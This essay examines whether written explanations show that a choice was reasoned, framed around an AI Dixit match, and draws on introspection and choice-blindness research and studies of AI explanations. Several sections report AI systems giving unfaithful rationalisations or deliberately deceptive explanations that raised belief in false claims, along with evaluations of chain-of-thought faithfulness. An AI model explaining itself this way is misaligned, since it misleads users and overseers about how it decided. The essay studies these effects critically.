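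A study of autistic people's experiences used Dixit cards similarly. According to the University of Plymouth, a team led by Gray Atherton and Liam Cross asked 35 autistic participants, in groups of five to eight, to play the card they felt best described autism and then explain why. The cards and explanations covered three themes: difficulties such as anxiety and exclusion, traits that help them excel, and how other people's perceptions divide autistic people from everyone else.

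Like the study's participants, a Dixit player choosing a decoy has to find a card for a word that somebody else supplied, so the study shows that people can give rich reasons for that kind of choice when asked. The researchers think the cards helped because participants didn't have to come up with inspiration on their own. If so, some participants may have picked a card on a vague feeling and found the reason in it afterwards. This would hardly damage the study, because what people say about being excluded is informative whenever they thought of it. It would matter a great deal to an organiser who wants the explanation to show how the player made the choice.

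Outside games, too, people often give their reasons only when somebody asks. For *Why Do You Say So?*, Götze and Schlangen collected 400 online discussions in which people asked for help identifying a bird. In one, two users answer that the bird is a song sparrow and give no reason. When the person who posted the photo asks what the giveaway was, one of the users mentions the pattern and colour, then describes features that would have pointed to two other kinds of sparrow. A Dixit voter explains a choice in a similar way if they include why the other cards were worse.

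Götze and Schlangen also built a game in which a player decides whether a description fits a picture of a bird, and a bot asks for the reason. The bot asks again if the answer has fewer than 20 characters, mentions fewer than a tenth of the features in the description, or copies from it. In one exchange, the player then listed features the first answer had left out. Such prompting is a good way to get longer explanations, but it also encourages players to list features they may not have considered when they decided.

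### Reasons written before the partner guesses

The most complete record of players' reasons comes from a different game, Codenames Duet, a cooperative word game for two. Shaikh, Ziems and colleagues (2023) collected 794 games with 7,703 turns from 153 paid players for *Modeling Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Inference with Codenames Duet*. The two players share a grid of 25 words. Each has a secret map of the nine words the partner should find and the three that lose the game immediately if guessed. On each turn, the clue-giver picks one or more target words, gives a one-word clue, and writes a reason connecting each target to the clue. The partner sees the clue and the number of targets but not the reasons, then guesses and writes a reason for each guess.

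This produced 9,519 reasons from clue-givers and 9,382 from guessers. Clue-givers aimed at 1.24 words per turn on average, so practically every target has a reason, whereas only 26% of rounds on Boiteajeux have one. Shaikh and colleagues asked for a reason every time, while the Boiteajeux storytellers could leave theirs out, which probably explains most of the difference.

The arrangement is close to the sealed explanation an organiser might want in a Dixit match, since clue-givers write their reasons before they see the guesses. However, the players also learned in advance what a reason should look like. One question in their qualifying quiz asked them to spot the phrase that was not an acceptable type of reason. "A computer has a mouse" and "a dog is a kind of animal" were acceptable, while "a doctor is smart" was not. As one would expect, the published reasons tend to be short statements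 about how two things are related, such as "tennis uses a racket" and "unicorns are similar to horses". They don't show how people would explain their clues without this guidance.

Shaikh and colleagues then had the language model GPT-3 rewrite the reasons in a uniform style, so that the models they trained would not pick up on differences in grammar. Most of the examples in their instructions to GPT-3 lose only a few words or a spelling mistake, but in one, the reason for connecting "night" and "club" changes from "i love night club" to "night club is a kind of club". The original doesn't explain much, but it suggests that the writer thought of night clubs because they like them, and the rewrite removes that personal detail.

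A model that had no part in choosing a clue can produce reasons like these. Shaikh and colleagues trained T5, a fairly small language model, to write the clue-giver's reason from only the clue and the target words. They scored its output from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the clue-giver's actual reason. T5 scored 69, while a reason picked at random from the training data scored 14. Some overlap is expected, since most reasons contain the clue and the target. Still, T5 came close to the clue-givers' wording with no information about how they had chosen their clues, much like the explainer attached to a random chooser.

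Knowing the reason for a clue helped little in predicting whether the partner would understand it. Another set of models received the clue, the target, the reason and the words left on the board, and predicted whether the partner would find the target. They scored 0.57 on a measure where random guessing scored 0.50. Adding information about the players' personalities raised the best score to 0.67. These models were small, and larger ones might do better. But a clue can fail even when the reason for it is sound. In one example, the clue-giver says "slip" to point to "fall" and "drop", but the partner thinks of a slip of paper and guesses "receipt" and "check".

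None of the example reasons that Shaikh and colleagues print mentions the partner or the three losing words, although a sensible clue-giver would reject a clue that might lead the partner to one of those words. As with "It's from *Top Hat*", the players explained why the clue fits but not why they expected it to work.

### Whether the card or the clue came first

A Dixit storyteller has both a card and a clue to explain, and the explanation may cover only one of them. *Dixit Odyssey Rules*, the rulebook for a version with up to twelve players, says the storyteller looks through six cards and then uses one of them to think of something to say. But Kommers and colleagues note that people often think of a clue before choosing a card.

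Suppose one player already wants to use the clue "Monty Hall" and plays the rabbit because it is the first card they get with three doors on it. Another player likes the rabbit, and its doors remind them of the puzzle. Both will say "three doors, like the puzzle", which tells the others why the first player chose the card and why the second chose the clue. A third player may have picked the rabbit only because they were tired of holding it, and then found the same clue. That player's explanation could be entirely true of the clue without explaining why they chose the card.

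An organiser could separate these cases a little by asking players to explain their choice of card before they give a clue. The existing records weren't collected this way. On Boiteajeux, the storyteller has one space for an explanation, after the vote. In the Codenames games, players entered the targets, then the clue and then the reasons, but they may have thought of the clue first and looked for words to go with it. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that players think about targets and clues in parallel.

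The museum players came closest to leaving a record of the order. Before telling a story, each storyteller wrote it in a notebook with the painting's title and covered the title with a sticky note. This proved that nobody had switched paintings after the vote, but the notebook had no line for the reason.

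## Whether people's own explanations match their choices

Kunda and Rabkina treat human explanations as a sign that a choice was not random, so the tenth condition relies on people being able to say why they chose something. The Dixit and Codenames records contain thousands of reasons, but nobody can check them because nobody knows what led those players to their choices. Psychologists have avoided this problem by influencing a choice, or secretly swapping its result, and then asking people to explain the choice.

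### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known experiment. Interviewers posing as consumer researchers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

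The effect also surprised the researchers, who had been trying unsuccessfully to influence people with the smell of the garments. They suggest that people were shopping around, and so passed over the first items they saw in favour of later ones. None of the four pairs of stockings can have stood out for its knit, sheerness or weave, which would be more plausible reasons for liking a pair.

Another of their experiments is closer to thinking of a clue. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, some of which were meant to steer the students' later answers. For example, students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of intended answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said Tide was the best-known detergent, or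 that their mother used it. When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect.

A Dixit clue could easily arise the same way. Somebody at the table mentions a quiz show, ten minutes later the rabbit card makes the storyteller think of "Monty Hall", and the storyteller sincerely attributes the clue to the three doors. The doors may well have mattered too. Nisbett and Wilson concede that in their own experiments the hidden influence was often only one of several causes, and that people may have been right that something else mattered more.

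### Inferring a reason

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly have caused it, using rules and beliefs they share with others, rather than by observing the actual cause. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may have asked themselves why people enjoy parties, then checked that the people they most dislike were not there. Such an explanation is correct when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

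If this is right, an outsider should be able to explain a choice as well as the person who made it. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave women a long file on a job applicant and varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect their own ratings. The two groups' answers were very similar, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement.

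Both groups were accurate about what had affected the ratings of intelligence. The women's reports correlated with the true effects at 0.94, and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the women's reports were almost unrelated to the true effects, and the outsiders did no better.

Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose a stricter definition of awareness: people must explain their choices more accurately than an observer who has only a general description of the situation. The reason "Three closed doors, like the puzzle" would not meet this standard, because any voter who knows the puzzle could give it.

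Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant data found evidence that people did have some access to them. In the stocking study, about a quarter of people would have picked the pair on the right even if position had no effect, so nobody can tell which of the people who chose it were influenced by its position. Nisbett and Wilson admit that some participants may have denied the influence to avoid looking silly. They also say that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would matter were no better than the participants' reports.

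The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, not its psychological causes, and that sceptics have misunderstood this. On this view, a shopper might know that they compared all four pairs, hesitated and settled on the last, without knowing why it appealed to them. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it is little help to the organiser of a Dixit match, because the tenth condition concerns why the player chose the card.

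### When people do know their reasons

Recent experiments have found that people can know a good deal about why they make their choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. Each option had nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the quality of its kitchen. Afterwards, people reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers also estimated these weights from the choices, and calculated the correlation between the two sets for each person. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies with homes and 0.57 in the one with films. For homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of only 0.44.

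People also described their own weights more accurately than outside observers did. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and received a bonus for accuracy. The participants received no such bonus, yet their correlations were higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This meets Nisbett and Wilson's own standard for awareness. People were less good at reporting how they had turned the weights into a choice, such as by looking at only one attribute. Only 35% to 47% got this completely right, though guessing would have given about 17%.

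These participants had an easier task than a storyteller. The researchers gave them a list of the attributes that could matter, which a storyteller doesn't have, and told them in advance to pay attention to how they chose. A person may know that they care more about size than about kitchens and still have no idea why "Monty Hall" came to mind before "a difficult choice".

### Defending a face one did not choose

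*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes the closest laboratory match to defending a card one did not pick. The experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to swap the faces, with a copy of the other face hidden behind each photograph. When the participant pointed to one, the experimenter laid both face down, slid the hidden copy across the table and covered the original with a sleeve. The participant then picked up the face they had rejected and explained why they had chosen it.

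Each person saw 15 pairs, three of which involved a swap. Two people were excluded because the experimenter performed the trick badly and they saw through it, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of these (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even when every swap they identified afterwards is included. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces looked less alike. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% believed they would notice such a trick.

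Johansson and colleagues recorded the reasons people gave for the swapped faces and for some of their real choices. Raters who didn't know which were which found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Reasons for swapped faces were about as long as the others, and people were no more likely to have nothing to say. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of cases.

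Many explanations fitted either face. A few were demonstrably false because they cited something that only the rejected face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. Others clearly came from the original choice, such as praise for the smile of a woman who looks solemn in the photograph.

A judge therefore could not have told the two kinds of explanation apart by how detailed, heartfelt or confident they sounded. Those qualities had a likelihood ratio of about 1, which means they provided no evidence. A judge who knew which face the person had originally chosen would have caught some of the false reasons.

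Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also make up their ordinary explanations, and that truthful ones are the exception. Their results don't establish this, since someone could give "She has a nice smile" as their actual reason for a real choice but make up the same reason after a swap.

*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) reports the Lund team's repeat of the experiment with 80 people, who detected 27.5% of the swaps. In a later study, Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that people often later remembered the swapped picture as their own choice. So it may not be enough for an organiser to collect reasons at the end of a match and trust players to remember what they were thinking.

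### Half an hour of questions

People notice more swaps if somebody first helps them remember how they chose. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the card trick with 30 students and also used three swaps per person. After two swaps, the student looked at the swapped photograph and explained the choice as usual. After the third, the photograph stayed face down while an interviewer questioned the student for 17 to 45 minutes.

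The interviewer asked the student to recall the moment when the photographs appeared and describe what happened next: where they looked first, how they compared the faces, and how they knew they had decided. The interviewer never asked why the student had chosen a face. One student described imagining how the woman would react to a hello. The student turned over the photograph only after giving this description.

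Students detected 20 of 25 swaps after an interview and 16 of 48 without one. These totals include swaps they identified only at the end of the session, sometimes after hearing about the trick. When they first saw the swapped photograph, they showed signs of noticing in 8 of the 25 cases with an interview and 5 of the 48 without.

This is good evidence that people often still remember a choice when they fail to use that memory, but weaker evidence that the students accurately described how they chose. Somebody who has spent half an hour recalling the face they chose will probably recognise that a different face is not it, whatever first attracted them to it. The interviewer also knew which photographs were swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that the interviewer suggested nothing about the faces, which they could check in the recordings, and that the whole purpose of the interview was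 to encourage students to remember.

An organiser can't spend half an hour on every clue, but could borrow part of the method by having players write their reasons with the card face down. The players would then have to rely on memory and couldn't search the picture for something that fits the clue.

### Noticing and saying nothing

The main recent challenge to these experiments is that people may notice the swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, with eight swaps per person. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs. They identified 83% of those they had not mentioned, and they rarely picked pairs that had not been swapped, so they were not just guessing. Their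 pupils also widened at the swapped pictures, a common sign of surprise, whether or not they had mentioned the swap.

Ten people never mentioned a swap during the experiment. Nine of them thought the wrong pictures were part of the procedure, and eight said they had made up reasons for the unchosen picture anyway.

The evidence was weaker in a second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white portraits of faces. Participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned, though their pupils still widened. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not fully apply to the original card trick, where a person hands over the photograph. But politeness could make people even less willing to object there. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments that people reported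 more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

The review *Beyond Cortical Signatures* still treats it as established that people report plausible theories about their behaviour instead of its causes. That claim is too sweeping given Morris and colleagues' results, and Grassi and colleagues have cast doubt on how often people fail to notice that their choice has been swapped. A Dixit player would probably notice a swapped card, since the cards are colourful and distinctive and the player has just matched one to a clue.

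Whether people noticed the swap, however, hardly matters for an explanation requirement. They could produce a suitable reason on request for a choice they had not made, either sincerely because they missed the swap or knowingly because they noticed it and went along.

### The same standard for people and machines

A fluent explanation therefore does not prove that a choice was reasoned, whether a person or a program gives it. An organiser who rejects a program because its reasons may not have produced its clues would, in fairness, also have to reject some of the human players, or explain why a program should meet a standard that people don't.

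One solution is to hold people and programs to the same standard, which Kunda and Rabkina consider reasonable. A match between people and a program is hard to interpret if the two sides play by different rules. It would also be odd to conclude that a program doesn't understand the cards because it rationalises, when people who understand them rationalise too.

It is hard to choose a standard for explanations. If a plausible explanation is enough, people will usually pass, but so will the random chooser with a good explainer. If the organiser demands a faithful explanation, nobody can check whether people have given one for any particular clue. Morris and colleagues' method could be used to test both people and programs. A player would make a hundred choices between two clues for a card, then say what it looks for in a clue, and would pass if its answer matched those choices better than an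 observer's description did. The test would have to take place outside the match, because each player gets too few turns as storyteller during it. It would also measure only how well players know their general preferences, which is less than the tenth condition requires.

The alternative is to hold machines to a higher standard because organisers can test them more thoroughly. A person can see the rabbit card for the first time only once, but an organiser can return a program to its state before it saw the card, paint over the doors and run it again. With enough access, the organiser can also inspect what happens inside the program. It would be strange to ignore this evidence just because it isn't available for people.

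People also start with an advantage, because there is plenty of evidence that they understand pictures. Suppose a judge is 95% sure that a human player understands them and 50% sure that a program does, and an accepted explanation multiplies the odds by 1.125, as it did for the lenient panel. The judge ends up 95.5% sure about the person and 53% sure about the program. The judge has applied the same rule to both and still has good reason to ask for more evidence from the program. But this argument covers only the general ability to understand pictures. People sometimes play a card because they are tired of holding it, so a judge has much less basis for being 95% sure that a person had a good reason for a particular clue.

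A higher standard can also become impossible to meet. If testers found that 70% of a program's reasons named something that had affected its clue, they would need a comparable figure for people to judge whether that was good or bad, and none of these experiments provides one for Dixit. An organiser who insisted on 100% might fail a program that explains its choices better than most of its opponents do.

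The two approaches are compatible if the organiser keeps the rules of the match separate from the conclusions people draw from it. Every player can write a reason before the vote under the same conditions, and the organiser can test the program further afterwards. Those tests would not change the program's score, but any claim that it had understood the cards would depend on them.

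## Why listeners accept fluent explanations

If every player writes down a reason for each card and clue, someone has to read those reasons and decide which to accept. The Eliza effect occurs in that reader, so the value of an explanation requirement depends on how easily readers are satisfied. Researchers have tested how easily this happens by changing only the explanation given for a request, recommendation or move.

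### Reasons with nothing in them

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the best-known experiment. In a university library in New York, an experimenter approached 120 people as they were about to start using a copier and asked to go first with 5 or 20 pages. Some heard only the request. Others also heard "because I'm in a rush", and others heard "because I have to make copies", which is hardly a reason, since anyone asking to use a copier has copies to make. The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

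| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues think that people follow a familiar script of agreeing to small requests that come with a reason, and that they consider the reason itself only when agreeing would inconvenience them.

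This result is less certain than its fame suggests. Each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, combines the small and large favours and finds that the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, with a standard error of about 11 points. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran similar experiments at copiers and got a different result. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently paying attention to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the popular version that people will agree to any request containing "because".

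Letting somebody use a copier is also different from believing them, and some people may have said yes to avoid an argument. Still, the experiment resembles what happens in a game of Dixit. A player who says "I picked it because it fitted the clue" gives the same kind of reason as the person who says they have to make copies, and friends will let it pass because nothing depends on it. A panel deciding whether a program understands pictures should be harder to satisfy, particularly if the organiser pays its members for being right.

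Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested empty explanations in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed their details because the algorithm required them. The other ten saw real explanations, which described how the app worked out calories and how certain it was.

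Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. The group given empty explanations and the group given real ones reported similar trust in the app, and both mostly trusted it more than the group without explanations.

With ten people per group, this is weak evidence. If explanations made no difference, two groups would still split four to zero about 9% of the time. One of the supposedly empty explanations also promised the best result from the recommended meal. Some participants mentioned that promise when they explained their choice, and the group without explanations apparently never saw it.

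Eiband and colleagues suggest that future studies compare real explanations with empty ones, rather than with no explanation. An organiser could easily do the same. If the panel accepts an empty explanation such as "I chose this clue because it suited the picture" nearly as often as a real one such as "three doors, like the puzzle", its other verdicts are weak evidence of whether a choice was reasoned.

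### Reasons for a frog

In the arcade game Frogger, a frog crosses a busy road and then a river, where it has to jump from log to log. A team at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a program that gives a reason for each of the frog's moves, in the kind of words a human player might use. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, describe the full version:

1. Sixty people played a version of Frogger that paused for ten seconds after each move and switched on the microphone, so that they could say why they had made it. Software transcribed what they said, and they could correct the text. This gave the team more than 2,000 moves with reasons.
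2. The team turned each situation into a string of symbols that recorded what was on the board, where the frog was, which move it had just made and how many lives it had left.
3. A neural network of a type common in machine translation learned to turn each string into the sentence that the player had spoken.
4. When an AI agent plays, the network receives the same kind of string for each of its moves and writes a new sentence, such as "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log."

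The string contains nothing about how the agent chose its move. A typical agent for this sort of game learns to estimate how much reward will follow each possible move in each situation, and picks the move with the highest estimate. A faithful explanation would be that the agent moved left because that move had the highest estimate. But the network that generates the explanation never receives these estimates, so it is a working example of the explainer attached to a random chooser.

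*Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), which presents an earlier version of this work, states that the sentences need not reflect how the agent really decides. The team wanted explanations that were quick and easy for non-experts to follow, and accepted that people might need other tools for accurate ones. By 2019 they had switched to "rationale", partly because "rationalization" can suggest making excuses.

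In the 2017 study, 53 people imagined sheltering under a dome while robots fetched their food, and watched three robots make identical moves. One robot gave reasons generated by the network, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed the numbers for its possible moves. Participants ranked the robot that gave reasons first most often, and one wrote, "He felt like a friend rather than a robot". They ranked the robot with the numbers last most often, although its display was the closest of the three to a faithful explanation.

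Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found something similar with software that classifies images. People underestimated the software's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had seen. They could also underestimate a Dixit program that truthfully reports a 61 per cent chance of splitting the table.

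In the 2019 study, 128 people watched videos of five moves. Each move came with a sentence from the network, a human player's sentence that three researchers had picked as the best, and a random sentence from the collection. People rated each sentence on four criteria, including whether it helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did. The network's sentences did better than the random ones on all four criteria and worse than the best human ones. Some raters gave the random sentences lower ratings because they were unrelated to the situation. So listeners check an explanation against what they can see. A Dixit panel would presumably reject a reason that mentions a boat if there is no boat on the card.

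Listeners cannot see how an agent chooses its moves, so they cannot check their guesses about it, and in this study they guessed freely. The team trained two versions of the network. One received only the squares near the frog and tended to write short reasons about the next step, while the other received the whole board and wrote longer ones. Another 65 people compared the two, and 48 had more confidence in the agent when it gave the longer reasons, while 15 had more confidence when it gave the shorter ones. They described the agent with longer reasons as thinking about future steps, and the other as simpler and prone to mistakes.

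Both sets of reasons explained the same five moves, which human players had made. The experiment included no agent that could have planned ahead or failed to. The raters formed opinions about two different minds based only on the style of the commentary, much as ELIZA's users formed opinions about a psychiatrist who didn't exist. Their ratings are good evidence that the sentences suited the board and sounded thoughtful, but they would have been the same for any player that made those moves.

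### Longer and more convincing

A modern language model needs no special training to write such reasons, and it can easily make them longer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether the length of an explanation affects people's confidence in the answer. A model answered a question, then explained its answer in a separate step. People read the explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Each of the 301 participants did this for 40 questions, most of which they could not have answered well on their own.

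With ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1, they scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so the explanations left out useful information about which answers were likely to be right.

A second experiment used explanations of three lengths. The long ones were typically 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at judging the answer, scoring 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word ones.

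A match organiser could therefore set a word limit for explanations as well as for clues. "Three closed doors, like the puzzle" gives the panel everything it can check. Another hundred words about game shows would probably make the panel more confident without giving it more evidence.

People also trusted an answer less when the explanation began with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues matched such phrases to the model's own probabilities, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so listeners can evidently use honest information when an explanation contains it.

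A dishonest explanation can do more damage than a false statement with no explanation. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 people each rated how true 20 news headlines or trivia statements were. They then saw an AI system's verdict on each one and could change their rating. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some people saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by the language model GPT-3. The honest and deceptive reasons did not differ measurably in length, tone or reading level.

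The deceptive explanations persuaded people more than the honest ones did, and they increased belief in false headlines more than wrong verdicts without a reason did. A habit of thinking twice, measured with a short test, did not reliably protect people. The paper mislabels one of its examples. It lists the statement that a plane's black box is black as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. One bad item among 28 trivia statements would hardly change the result.

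People were less convinced when the reason did not logically support the verdict. This finding is useful for news, but it helps a Dixit panel very little. A rationalisation for "Monty Hall" usually has that logical support, because the three doors fit the clue even if the player noticed them only afterwards.

### Telling real reasons from invented ones

Steyvers and Danry asked people whether an answer was right. A Dixit clue has no right answer, and the panel has to judge whether the explanation describes how the player chose it. Fewer experiments test that judgment directly, and their results are worse.

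In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people eight difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with an AI model's answers, half of which were wrong. Five groups of 25 people judged whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The first group saw only the answers. The second saw the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it wrote before answering, and the third saw a summary of that text. The fourth saw a different model's argument for each answer, and the fifth saw arguments for and against.

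Participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the other model's arguments and 56.5% of the chains of thought. The explanations they most often found helpful therefore came from a model that had no access to the process that produced the answer. A chain of thought may not describe that process faithfully, but it was at least generated before the answer.

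The study is less clear about whether these explanations mislead people about the answers themselves. People who saw the one-sided argument accepted 74% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones, compared with 60% and 54% for people who saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues emphasise the four-point rise for wrong answers, but with only about 100 wrong answers per group, it could easily be chance. The 14-point rise for right answers is more likely to be real.

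Presenting arguments on both sides gave the best balance, with 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones accepted. An organiser could try this by also giving the panel a written argument that the player drew the clue from a list and found the doors afterwards. But a language model could write such an argument for every clue in the match, so it would remind the panel of that possibility without helping it identify which clues had really come from a list.

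Palod and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Manasi Sharma and others, in which people who saw only one answer at a time found answers with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as answers with faithful ones. A Dixit panel normally sees one explanation at a time too, since each player gives a single reason for each choice.

People struggle to see which parts of a chain of thought mattered, even when they can read all of it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took chains of thought for simple school mathematics problems, removed one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model write the next sentence again. If the new sentence had a different meaning, the removed one had influenced it. Eighty people with university degrees then tried to pick the influential sentence out of four. They were right 29% of the time, compared with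 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Spending more time per question did not help. On half the questions, most people agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time.

One question shows why. A model working out how far James runs wrote that each sprint is 60 metres. The correct answer was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model went on to something else. The more obvious candidate was the sentence that repeats the problem, including the 60 metres.

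This example also shows a weakness of the test. The original problem also gave the 60 metres, so the model could still find the figure there after the researchers removed the sentence that repeated it. A reader who chose that sentence was wrong about the effect of removing it, but had a sensible idea of what the model's text was about. The result is therefore good evidence that people can't predict how a model's text will change, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand its reasons.

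AI judges may also accept fluent explanations too easily. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested them on chains of thought in which the researchers had planted an error at a known place or deleted some of the steps. The judges found it much harder to locate an error than to notice that there was one, and they consistently overrated reasoning with missing steps. Under the test, a chain of thought is faithful if its steps properly support the answer. A good rationalisation also meets that standard, so a judge with a perfect score might still accept every reason from the random chooser's explainer.

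AI readers do better when they have to use an explanation instead of grading it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), AI models read another model's explanation of a decision and predicted what that model would do in other cases. The explanations generally helped, but about 7% of those from the most advanced models and about 15% of those from small models led every predictor to the wrong answer.

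Training a panel to do better would be hard because nobody has a reliable set of correct answers to train it on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers measure faithfulness in several indirect ways, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions about the same explanation.

### When the explanation is part of the work

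Some researchers in computational creativity, the field that builds programs to paint, compose or write, accept invented explanations. Charnley, Pease and Colton (2012), in *On the Notion of Framing in Computational Creativity*, point out that people judge human art in context, wanting to know what the artist was trying to express, how the artist felt while making the piece and how it relates to other people's work. Charnley and colleagues call this information framing and consider how a program could supply it for its own work. They allow the account to be fictional, as artists' accounts of themselves often are.

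The idea has become popular in the field. Cook, Colton and colleagues (2019) surveyed the research in *Framing In Computational Creativity*. They describe framing as a narrative context for what the software does and why, and consider it an important part of building creative software.

Fairness is another reason for this work. In *On Acid Drops and Teardrops*, Colton, Cook and colleagues argue that people can be naturally biased against things made by software, and that Turing-style tests comparing programs with humans have made this bias worse. If a painter's remarks about a painting add to its value, a program that can't comment on its work is at a disadvantage. The Dixit challenge avoids part of this problem by hiding which player is the machine.

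Framing is a fair aim when the purpose is entertainment. The museum visitor who told a story about octopuses on Kefalonia had misread the painting, and the artist loved the story. A program could tell a story like that after a round of Dixit, and people might well enjoy playing with it more than with a program that reports percentages. An untrue story harms nobody, at least if the players know that the program makes its stories up. Writing a good one takes some skill, which a jury could judge as it would any other short fiction.

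The same story is useless as evidence of how the program chose its card. Framing gives an audience more to find in a work, whereas Kunda and Rabkina wanted explanations so that the program would not get credit for what the audience imagined. People can forgive a painter for inventing the origin of a picture because they rarely doubt that the painter had something in mind, but a panel judging a Dixit program is trying to find out whether the program chose its card for a reason.

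An organiser who wants both could ask for two texts. The program could tell the players any story after the vote, but it would also give the referee a short, sealed statement of what led to its choice. That statement might be invented too, but if it names something specific, such as the three doors, the referee has something to test.

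## AI players that gave reasons for their moves

Researchers who have AI models play games often make them write a reason for each move. This is the closest anyone has come to testing Kunda and Rabkina's tenth condition, although none of these matches met all ten. The models have written thousands of reasons, but few researchers have compared those reasons with the moves.

### Five models and a random player

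Balepur and colleagues had five vision-language models and one random player play 20 games of Dixit together. The random player picked its cards at random and drew its clues from a list of 30 that GPT-4o had written. The models were 2024 versions, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

The storyteller first chose a card from its hand. In a separate step, it saw that card, filled in a field called "thought", and then wrote a clue. With a human storyteller, by contrast, it is hard to know whether the card or the clue came first. Balepur and colleagues also asked the models for reasons for their other decisions.

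| Player | Average points | Average finishing position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.25 | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.55 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 25.25 | 3.1 |
| InternVL2-8B | 22.70 | 3.7 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 18.80 | 4.5 |
| Random player | 8.85 | 5.9 |

The models' choices clearly depended on the cards and the clues. The random player nearly always came last, and even the weakest model averaged more than twice its score. The models also finished in the same order as on two public leaderboards. Five models would match that order by chance once in 120 times.

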